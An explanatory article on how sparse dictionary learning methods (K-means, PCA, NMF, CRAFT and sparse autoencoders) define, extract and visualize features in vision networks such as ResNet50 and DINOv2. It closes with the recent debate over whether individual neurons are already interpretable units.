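# How sparse dictionary learning defines and measures features in vision networks

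## What is a feature, and why look beyond single neurons?

A vision network is a program that turns an image into an output, such as a class label, by way of millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights; nobody writes them by hand. Between the pixels and the label the network computes long lists of further numbers, layer after layer, and whatever it has picked up about grass, wheels or whiskers sits somewhere in those lists. Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for getting it out. Such a method learns a large set of reference vectors and rewrites each list as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers then treat the amount of each reference vector as a *feature*, a quantity that they read from the network's numbers and take to be one thing the network represents. (Many papers write "concept" for the same thing.)

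Researchers moved away from a simpler plan, which was to skip the dictionary and treat each number in the lists as a feature.

### From an image to activations

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an image, or for one position in it. Two networks that come up often in this field arrange their activations differently.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet50, a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records how well each filter matches at each position. The results of one filter across all positions form a channel. ResNet50 has 16 blocks of such layers, arranged in four stages. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so information from an early block can reach much later blocks almost unchanged. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels,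 the first stage produces a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 256 channels. Later stages have fewer positions and more channels, and the last produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels. The network then averages each channel over those 49 positions, which gives one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image, called the penultimate layer. A final linear step turns this vector into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

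A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. In the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), a learned matrix maps each patch's pixels to a vector, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and comes to represent the whole image. Every layer mixes information between the vectors (self-attention) and also transforms each vector separately. The vectors stay the same length through all the layers.

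Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, on 142 million images without labels. During training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second copy, both on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the first copy but not the second. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version that turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each: 256 for patches in a 16-by-16 grid, one for the class token, and four extra vectors called registers.

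Even "the activation at layer 6" can be ambiguous. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extracts eight different vectors from inside every transformer block, so researchers describing a feature have to specify which vector they used.

### Neurons, directions, probes and R²

A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation. Channel 300 of the 2,048 in ResNet50's last stage is a neuron.

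A *direction* is a fixed mixture of neurons. An activation's value along a direction is the dot product of the two, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, the activation (2, 1) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case in which one coordinate has all the weight.

A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, such as the share of a photograph that grass covers. If the probe works, the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the probe may have found something merely correlated with the quantity, and that testing whether the network uses the quantity requires an intervention, such as overwriting that part of the activation and checking whether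 the network's behaviour changes.

*R²* is the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction or reconstruction explains. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance. If the variance is 10 and the average squared error is 1.2, *R²* is 0.88.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron may respond to one concept or to several. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies neurons by the 50 samples that activate each one most strongly. One neuron responds only to image patches with lamps. Another responds strongly to people in some images and to brackets in others, and a third responds to both donuts and carrots. Researchers call the lamp neuron *monosemantic* and the other two *polysemantic*. Different neurons can also respond to the same concept, as in *VisionLogic* (2025), where two units of a ResNet both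 detect the ears of foxes.

These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is, which seems to vary by network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that many neurons in the early layers of one image classifier correspond to clean features such as curves, while such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

Part of the explanation is that in some places the coordinates have no particular meaning. A transformer's layers pass along a running vector, and no step singles out its separate coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a network that behaves identically but has entirely different neurons. There is therefore no reason to expect a feature to line up with a coordinate there. ResNet50, however, sets negative values to zero one coordinate at a time, which gives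 some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis, and they count convolutional networks among the examples. Yet polysemantic neurons appear in those networks too, so there must also be another cause.

### Superposition, with three directions in a plane

Their candidate explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and that this works because few features are present at once.

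For example, a layer with two neurons could store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (0.87, 0.5) for grass, (−0.87, 0.5) for wheel and (0, −1) for whiskers. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features in the image. The last three columns of the table show the result of reading the activation along each direction.

| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Grass reading | Wheel reading | Whiskers reading |
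|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| wheel | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| whiskers | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| grass and wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic. It has the same value for grass as for a wheel, so labelling it by the images that activate it most would group two unrelated things together. Reading the activation along the feature directions works better. When only one feature is present, setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When two are present, their readings drop to half their correct size, and when all three are present, the activation is the same as for an empty image.

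How much this matters depends on how often the features appear in the same image. If each is present in 1% of images, independently of the others, then 99% of the images with any of these features have exactly one, and the scheme almost never fails. If each is present in half of all images, 57% of the images with any of them have at least two, and the scheme is useless.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network learns such arrangements through training alone. They trained a small network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Features stored this way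 can interfere with each other. Levine calculates that in a regular pentagon, when two neighbouring features are present at full strength, the reading for each is 1.31 instead of 1.

Real layers have far more than two dimensions, so they can fit many more directions. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to each other. But if pairs of directions may overlap slightly, up to some small fixed dot product, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

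So superposition is possible, and small networks do learn it. It is less clear whether it explains the polysemantic neurons of large networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis. The survey cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. It also notes that dictionary methods can return interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding interpretable features with these methods is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

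### The linear representation hypothesis

The picture with three directions generalises to the assumption on which most of this field rests. Write an activation as a row *a* of *d* numbers. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, there is a *dictionary* D, a table of *c* rows with *d* numbers each, and a *code* z of *c* coefficients, such that

a ≈ zD.

In words, the activation is approximately a weighted sum of the rows of D. Each row is an *atom*, and each coefficient in z is the value of one feature. Three conditions apply:

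- The dictionary is *overcomplete*: it has many more atoms than the activation has coordinates (c ≫ d).
- The atoms have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal: the dot product of any two different atoms is at most a small ε in absolute value.
- The code is *sparse*: at most k of its coefficients differ from zero, with k ≪ c.

For DINOv2, Fel, Wang and colleagues used d = 768 neurons, c = 32,000 atoms and k = 8 active atoms per patch. The dictionary therefore has about 42 atoms per neuron, and one atom in 4,000 is active for any given patch. Sums of these active atoms reconstruct the activations with an R² above 0.88, which is high for only eight atoms but leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained.

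"Linear" describes only how features combine to form an activation. The computation from pixels to a whisker feature can be as nonlinear as the network's layers allow. But once the feature has a direction, the next layer can detect it in a single step, because a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs. This is the main theoretical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions.

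Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the three conditions are at most necessary for features that a human can understand, and that a dictionary could meet all three with atoms that mean nothing to anyone. The formula a ≈ zD also describes one activation at a time, so it does not use the relationship between neighbouring patches of a photograph, which usually show the same object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that a patch's true neighbours in DINOv2 help to predict its activation better than random patches from the same image do.

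The second condition seems doubtful for DINOv2. Its learned dictionary contains pairs of atoms that point in nearly opposite directions along one axis, with a dot product close to −1. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The weak version has good support, but in practice researchers use dictionary learning as if the strong version were approximately true.

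### From patches of photographs to activations

Sparse dictionary learning is older than the vision networks it is now used to study. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used small patches of natural photographs to learn a dictionary of patterns, called atoms. They looked for atoms that could rebuild each patch with a small reconstruction error and few active coefficients, meaning that only a few atoms were used at a time. Although edges weren't built into the method, the atoms it learned were short, oriented, edge-like patterns, much like those that cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to.

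Researchers later applied the same objective to a network's activations instead of pixels. In a trained network the directions are unknown, so the method has to infer the dictionary and the codes together from activations alone. This is harder than the example in the table above, where someone who already knows the three directions can decode the row "grass and wheel" perfectly, because the sparsest non-negative mixture that gives (0, 1) is one part grass and one part wheel.

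Much of the recent momentum came from work on language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) learned dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 atoms active at a time. In vision, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) learned 10,000 atoms from the penultimate layer of ResNet50 and scored each resulting feature by how much computation the network needs to produce it.

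### Why the definition matters

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network may well detect something real that no human has a word for. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They prefer this third definition, though they admit it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on how the network acts on that concept. The complexity study of ResNet50 uses a working definition, in which a feature is a number that dictionary learning extracts from the activations.

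What researchers conclude about features, including how many a network has, depends on which definition they choose. ResNet50's penultimate layer has 2,048 features if a feature is a neuron, 10,000 if it is a coefficient in that study's dictionary, and infinitely many if any function counts. The 10,000 is a setting, about five atoms per neuron, and doesn't measure how many things the network represents.

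Feature rankings also depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has one grass atom that adds 2 points to a class score in a tenth of all images, for an average contribution of 0.2. A larger dictionary might split it into mown lawn and tall grass, each active in half of those images. Each new feature would then average 0.1 and rank lower, even though the network's weights are unchanged. A complexity score would probably change too, because it depends on how early in the network a linear probe can predict the coefficient, and distinguishing a lawn from a meadow plausibly takes more layers than detecting green.

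## How does a sparse dictionary method extract features?

Dictionary methods differ in many details, but they all look for atoms and codes that rebuild a network's activations with little error. Suppose a researcher records n activations and stacks them as the rows of a table A. The method searches for a table of codes Z, with one row per activation, and a dictionary D, with one row per atom, that minimise

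‖A − ZD‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in A and their reconstructions in ZD.

### Why reconstruction error is not enough

A layer with two neurons might have a dictionary of three atoms: (1, 0) for ears, (0, 1) for whiskers and (0.6, 0.8) for a cat's face. If an image produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), the code (1.2, 1.6, 0) rebuilds it exactly, as 1.2 parts ears and 1.6 parts whiskers. The code (0, 0, 2) also rebuilds it exactly, as 2 parts cat's face, and so do infinitely many mixtures of the two codes. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so the error can't be used to choose between them.

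A sparse dictionary method extracts features by using a sparsity penalty on its coefficients. The two common penalties are the number of non-zero coefficients, called L0, and the sum of their absolute values, called L1.

| Code | Error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both penalties favour a single feature for the cat's face over separate features for its ears and whiskers. This preference is an assumption about how networks store information, and the activation doesn't confirm it. If the network stores ears and whiskers separately and the image contains both, the sparsest code misidentifies the network's features.

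Reconstruction error alone also can't determine which atoms to use. In this example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two neurons, and together they reconstruct every possible activation. Without a further constraint, a dictionary method could just return the neurons it started with.

### Clustering and PCA

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) showed that the main extraction methods all minimise the same error but add different constraints.

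| Method | Constraint on the codes | Constraint on the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | one coefficient is 1, the rest are 0 | none |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | none | length 1, at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative values | no negative values |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | a small network computes them, and few are non-zero | usually length 1 |

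K-means sorts activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as an atom. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) used k-means in a method called ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments per image) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches every segment to the network's input size, records the activations, clusters them and discards the segments that lie far from their cluster's centre. For police vans, the clusters include tyres and the police logo. The weakness is that each segment belongs to only one cluster, so a segment showing both ears and whiskers has to go in a cluster for ears, a cluster for whiskers or a separate one.

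PCA's atoms are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. For a given number of atoms, no other dictionary reconstructs the activations with less error. But perpendicular atoms cannot outnumber the neurons, so PCA cannot produce an overcomplete dictionary. It can also miss a feature that is equally present in every image, such as a dog's head in a set of dog photographs, because the feature adds no variance. And its reconstructions can contain negative values, which a layer that sets negatives to zero never produces.

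*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared K-means, PCA and NMF in a framework called ICE. The paper recommends NMF, although later papers sometimes list ICE as a PCA method. When the researchers replaced activations with each method's reconstructions, PCA preserved the network's outputs best, with NMF close behind and K-means last. They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted region of an image to one of five candidate features. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, people chose correctly 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with K-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. NMF beat PCA in all three settings tested, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant in only one.

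Measurements by Fel, Boutin and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes are consistent with this. On ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. The share of coefficients equal to zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for K-means. NMF is therefore almost as accurate as PCA, but its codes are only mildly sparse. NMF forbids negative values, which tends to produce zeros but doesn't require them. All three codes in the cat example are non-negative, so all three would be valid NMF codes.

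### Extracting features with NMF

The best-known NMF pipeline for vision is CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CRAFT*. It works as follows:

1. Choose the images that the network assigns to a class, such as "chain saw", whatever their true labels. Keeping only correctly classified images would hide some of the network's mistakes and biases.
2. Cut random crops from these images and enlarge them to the network's input size. ACE's irregular segments need filler around them, which can distort the activations, whereas most modern networks have already seen crops during training.
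3. Run the crops through the network up to a layer whose values are never negative. In a convolutional network, average each channel over all positions, so that each crop gives one activation.
4. Factorise the table of activations A into non-negative codes Z and a non-negative dictionary D.
5. For each atom, look at the crops with the largest coefficients and decide what they have in common. For "chain saw", the atoms seem to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

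Step 4 is difficult because finding the best Z and D together is computationally intractable in general. But if either one is fixed, finding the best value of the other is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The solver therefore alternates between improving the codes Z and the dictionary D until the error stops falling. This leads to a local minimum of the joint problem, which may not be the best solution. Several different factorisations can also fit the same activations.

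For a new image, the dictionary stays fixed and only the code is unknown. *Non-negative least squares* finds the non-negative code with the smallest squared error. For example, suppose the dictionary has two atoms, (1, 0) for ears and (0.6, 0.8) for a cat's face, and the activation is (0.2, 1.6). Ordinary least squares gives the code (−1, 2), which fits exactly but means "two cat's faces minus one pair of ears". Non-negative least squares gives (0, 1.4), which leaves a squared error of 0.64 but uses only things that an image could contain.

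Fel and colleagues used the same procedure in their complexity study of ResNet50. They chose NMF over PCA because it allows more atoms than neurons and suits a layer without negative values. But an overcomplete dictionary brings back the problem from the cat example, because several non-negative codes may fit an activation equally well. Least squares does not determine which one to use, so a feature's value may depend on which code the solver reaches.

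CRAFT can also split a feature that is hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops in which the feature is strongest, records their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those activations. The reasoning is that a classifier gradually merges everything belonging to a class towards the output, so parts that are blended in the last layer may still be separate a few layers earlier.

### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

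Solving a separate least-squares problem for every activation is slow, and standard NMF solvers don't process data in small batches. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Archetypal SAE* that one step of an NMF solver resembles one layer of a neural network: it takes weighted sums and then sets negative values to zero. An SAE learns to do the whole job in a single such step. (Matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, is a compromise between the two.)

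An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* computes a code from an activation a, and the *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ((a − b)E + e)

â = zD + b

Here E is a table of encoder weights with one column per atom, e is a list of offsets called biases, b is a typical activation that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and D is the dictionary. The function σ, called the non-linearity, determines which coefficients stay above zero. Training starts from arbitrary weights. It repeatedly takes a batch of activations, computes their codes and reconstructions, measures a loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, one pass through the encoder gives the features of a new image.

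The three main types of SAE differ in the non-linearity and the loss.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, where λ controls how much sparsity counts. The penalty makes every coefficient smaller, including those that should be large, which is called shrinkage. In the cat example with λ = 0.4, the code with the lowest loss is (0, 0, 1.8) instead of (0, 0, 2), because the smaller coefficient adds 0.04 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.08. Halving all the codes and doubling the length of all the atoms would also halve the penalty, without changing the reconstructions or making the codes sparser. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the atoms' length at 1.

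**TopK** is a non-linearity that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it on language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The loss is just the squared error, so there is no shrinkage. The researcher sets the number of active atoms directly instead of searching for the right λ.

**JumpReLU** gives each atom its own threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs to minimize squared error plus λ times the number of non-zero coefficients.

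To see why the thresholds help, suppose the encoder multiplies the activation (1.2, 1.6) by each of the three atoms. The results are 1.2 for ears, 1.6 for whiskers and 2 for the cat's face. The ears and whiskers values are positive only because those atoms overlap with the cat's face.

| Non-linearity | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| ReLU with a bias of −1.6 | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) |
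| TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |

Plain ReLU counts the same content twice. A negative bias removes the false coefficients but also lowers the correct one from 2 to 0.4. Multiplying by 5 would restore it here, but an image in which the cat's face is twice as strong would then get a coefficient of 12 instead of 4. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this because they select the active atoms separately from measuring how active they are.

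One weakness of TopK is that it uses the same number of atoms for a patch of empty sky as for a crowded street. JumpReLU's fixed threshold is also a weakness, because at 1.8 it would let all three atoms through if the activation were twice as strong. A trained encoder can reduce such errors, since its weights don't have to equal the atoms.

JumpReLU is also awkward to train. Changing a threshold slightly usually has no effect on a given activation, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by averaging over many activations, a few of which are so close to the threshold that raising it slightly would switch them off. Training raises the threshold if losing these activations would add less than λ each to the reconstruction error, and lowers it if losing them would add more. The method estimates this trade-off from the activations within a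 narrow window around the threshold.

Most direct comparisons of these designs use language models. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grows with dictionary size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and found that JumpReLU was at least as accurate as TopK, and often slightly better.

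### Atoms that never fire

Some atoms in an SAE become *dead*, meaning that they no longer activate on any input. A dead atom contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no signal for improving it, and it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens (pieces of text). They found that up to 90% of atoms died without countermeasures.

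Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* how this can happen even when there are enough atoms for every feature. Consider a TopK SAE with k = 1, two atoms, and two equally common features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that never appear together. If one atom's encoder weights give it the larger value for both features, it fires every time and the other atom never does. The active atom's error is lowest when it points halfway between the two features, at (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each. Giving each feature its own atom would bring the error to zero, but no small change to the weights reduces the error, so training remains stuck with one dead atom and one that responds to two unrelated features.

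An older remedy, *resampling*, periodically gives dead atoms new starting weights. Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the atoms and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the error the active atoms leave behind. With both changes, only 7% of the atoms in a dictionary of 16 million were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts this auxiliary loss to a model that spreads its active atoms over several layers of a network.

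*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data and found that, even with the auxiliary loss, dead atoms became more common when only about 15 atoms were active per input. This happened with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active atoms across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. Many of these atoms did fire occasionally, but so rarely that they counted as dead. The result fits Tang and colleagues' explanation that training settles into a poor solution.

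Dead atoms may be a smaller problem in vision networks, at least with modest dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found none in 2,000-atom ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU SAEs trained on DINOv2.

### Comparing error at equal sparsity

Any method can reduce its error by using more atoms at once, so a fair comparison must hold sparsity constant. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared methods this way on four vision networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the transformers DINO, SigLIP and ViT. They recorded activations for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, which gave more than 60 million vectors for ConvNeXt and more than 250 million for DINO. They trained the dictionaries for 50 passes over this data, generally with five atoms per neuron.

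The comparison included the three types of SAE and two relatives of NMF, *Semi-NMF* and *Convex-NMF*. Ordinary NMF was not an option because it requires non-negative activations. Both relatives keep the codes non-negative, but Semi-NMF lets the atoms take any values, while Convex-NMF requires each atom to be a weighted average of actual activations. The comparison excluded PCA, whose codes aren't sparse, and K-means, whose sparsity is fixed.

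On all four networks, the SAEs had lower error than Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF at the same sparsity. For DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and 90% of the coefficients at zero, the results were:

| Method | R² | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 10% |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 10% |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.839 | 16% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 33% |
| Convex-NMF | 0.555 | 45% |

The large gap probably reflects how easy the methods are to train more than what they can represent. An SAE's codes are non-negative, so any SAE solution also satisfies the constraints of Semi-NMF, and a perfect Semi-NMF solver could never do worse than an SAE at the same sparsity. The researchers trained Semi-NMF by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, which evidently stopped well short of the best solution. Convex-NMF does have a tighter constraint, but archetypal SAEs, which restrict their atoms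 in nearly the same way, reached an R² of 0.893. The comparison is a good reason to use SAEs on hundreds of millions of activations, but it is weaker evidence about smaller problems, where a classical solver may have time to find a good answer.

The degree of sparsity also varies between dictionaries. If 90% of a patch's coefficients are zero in a 2,000-atom dictionary, about 200 atoms are still active, compared with 8 in the 32,000-atom DINOv2 dictionary described earlier.

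A lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity does not guarantee better features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with an atom for every possible activation. It would get the best possible score, reconstructing every activation perfectly with one active atom at a time, but it would be useless because it would only list the activations without breaking them into parts.

### Showing a feature to a person

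The methods above produce unlabeled directions and coefficients. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers visualize it, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to show the images or crops in which its coefficient is largest. Zhang and colleagues use five such images per feature. These real photographs are easy to understand, but they show only the extreme cases. An atom that responds strongly to cats' faces and weakly to many other things would seem to respond only to cats.

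A heat map shows where in an image the feature is present. The map is easy to make if the method computes a separate code for every position. ICE does this for ResNet50's last stage, which gives a 7-by-7 map that can be enlarged and laid over the photograph. Zhang and colleagues rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and highlight the areas above 0.5. If each image's map is rescaled separately, this will highlight some area even in a photograph that barely contains the feature.

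Fel, Picard and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different features. That doesn't seem to follow from ICE's equations, which use one dictionary for all positions.

CRAFT averages over positions before it factorises, so its codes contain no locations. To recover them, it computes how a small change to each pixel would change a feature's coefficient. This requires a derivative through the least-squares problem, which CRAFT calculates from the conditions the solution must satisfy, without differentiating through the solver's steps. A slower alternative is to hide parts of the image one at a time, solve for the code again, and see when the coefficient drops. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's maps linked the decision mainly to a feature that usually responds to dirt and another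 that usually responds to the ski trousers of people clearing snow.

The third way is to create an image that makes the feature as strong as possible. A program starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the activation's value along the atom. Without restrictions, the program tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but looks meaningless to a person. Fel and colleagues avoid this by treating the image as a sum of waves, fixing the strength of each wave, and letting the program change only how the waves line up, so it can't add extra fine detail. The resulting images can reveal a pattern that the top photographs obscure. If every photograph with a high coefficient shows a dog on a lawn, an optimised image may show whether the feature responds to the dog or the grass.

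## Is a feature a neuron, a direction or something larger?

Dictionary methods give every atom its own coefficient, so they assume that a feature is a single direction. In 2026, researchers challenged this assumption. Some argued that a network's own neurons are good enough units and that learning a dictionary is unnecessary. Others argued that one direction is not enough to represent a property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve, and that a feature is often a group of directions.

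### The case for neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron in vision responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google introduced in 2014. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that presented the neuron, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it and others like it. According to the new reading, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, it is a V-shape neuron, and InceptionV1 has over a hundred similar neurons that detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects.

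Any two things have something in common, so a label invented after looking at cats and cars proves little by itself. But "V shape" makes predictions that "cat or car" does not. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push its value in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face does not. These images are hand-picked, and they don't show how well the V shape predicts the neuron's value across a whole dataset.

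The retraining experiment is better evidence. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things. If this holds up, the original network's messy neurons came from a flawed design, not from superposition. Anyone who has to explain the original network still has to deal with those neurons.

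The rest of the evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's value, so each neuron has a positive pole and a negative one. This makes 90% less impressive than it sounds. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be different. (A neuron that can't go below zero, as in ResNet50, has only one pole.)

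In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron looks polysemantic by its inputs, because it fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the word "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

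Two further results support using neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a language model produces an output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a second model used to distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.

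The main objection concerns what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. For example, a critic could say that the "John" neuron responds to two concepts, the evangelist and the software, that happen to share a spelling. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Larger models may not be simpler either. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open language models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

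### How much of this carries over to vision?

The InceptionV1 results come from a vision network, but the language results carry over to vision less easily, partly because they use "neuron" in a narrower sense. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes each vector separately. The MLP expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a non-linearity to each unit and maps the result back. Tigges and colleagues count only those hidden units as neurons. Their definition excludes the coordinates of the running vector that passes from layer to layer, which is the vector the DINOv2 dictionary rebuilds.

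Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition should occur in the running vector (the residual stream) but not in the MLP neurons. The reasons given are that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the running vector has a much greater need for compression. If so, someone could find neurons inside DINOv2's MLPs that each represent one feature and still need a dictionary for its patch vectors.

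ResNet50 is an intermediate case. It also passes along a running total, but the total's channels form a privileged basis, so Cammarata's argument might well apply. Testing this would take an audit of ResNet50's neurons. The InceptionV1 work can't replace that audit, because it found that the answer depends on the architecture.

### The case for single directions

Individual neurons do not account for all the features that dictionary learning finds in InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's early layers, where researchers already knew of neurons that detect curves at various orientations. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps left by those neurons, and they also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

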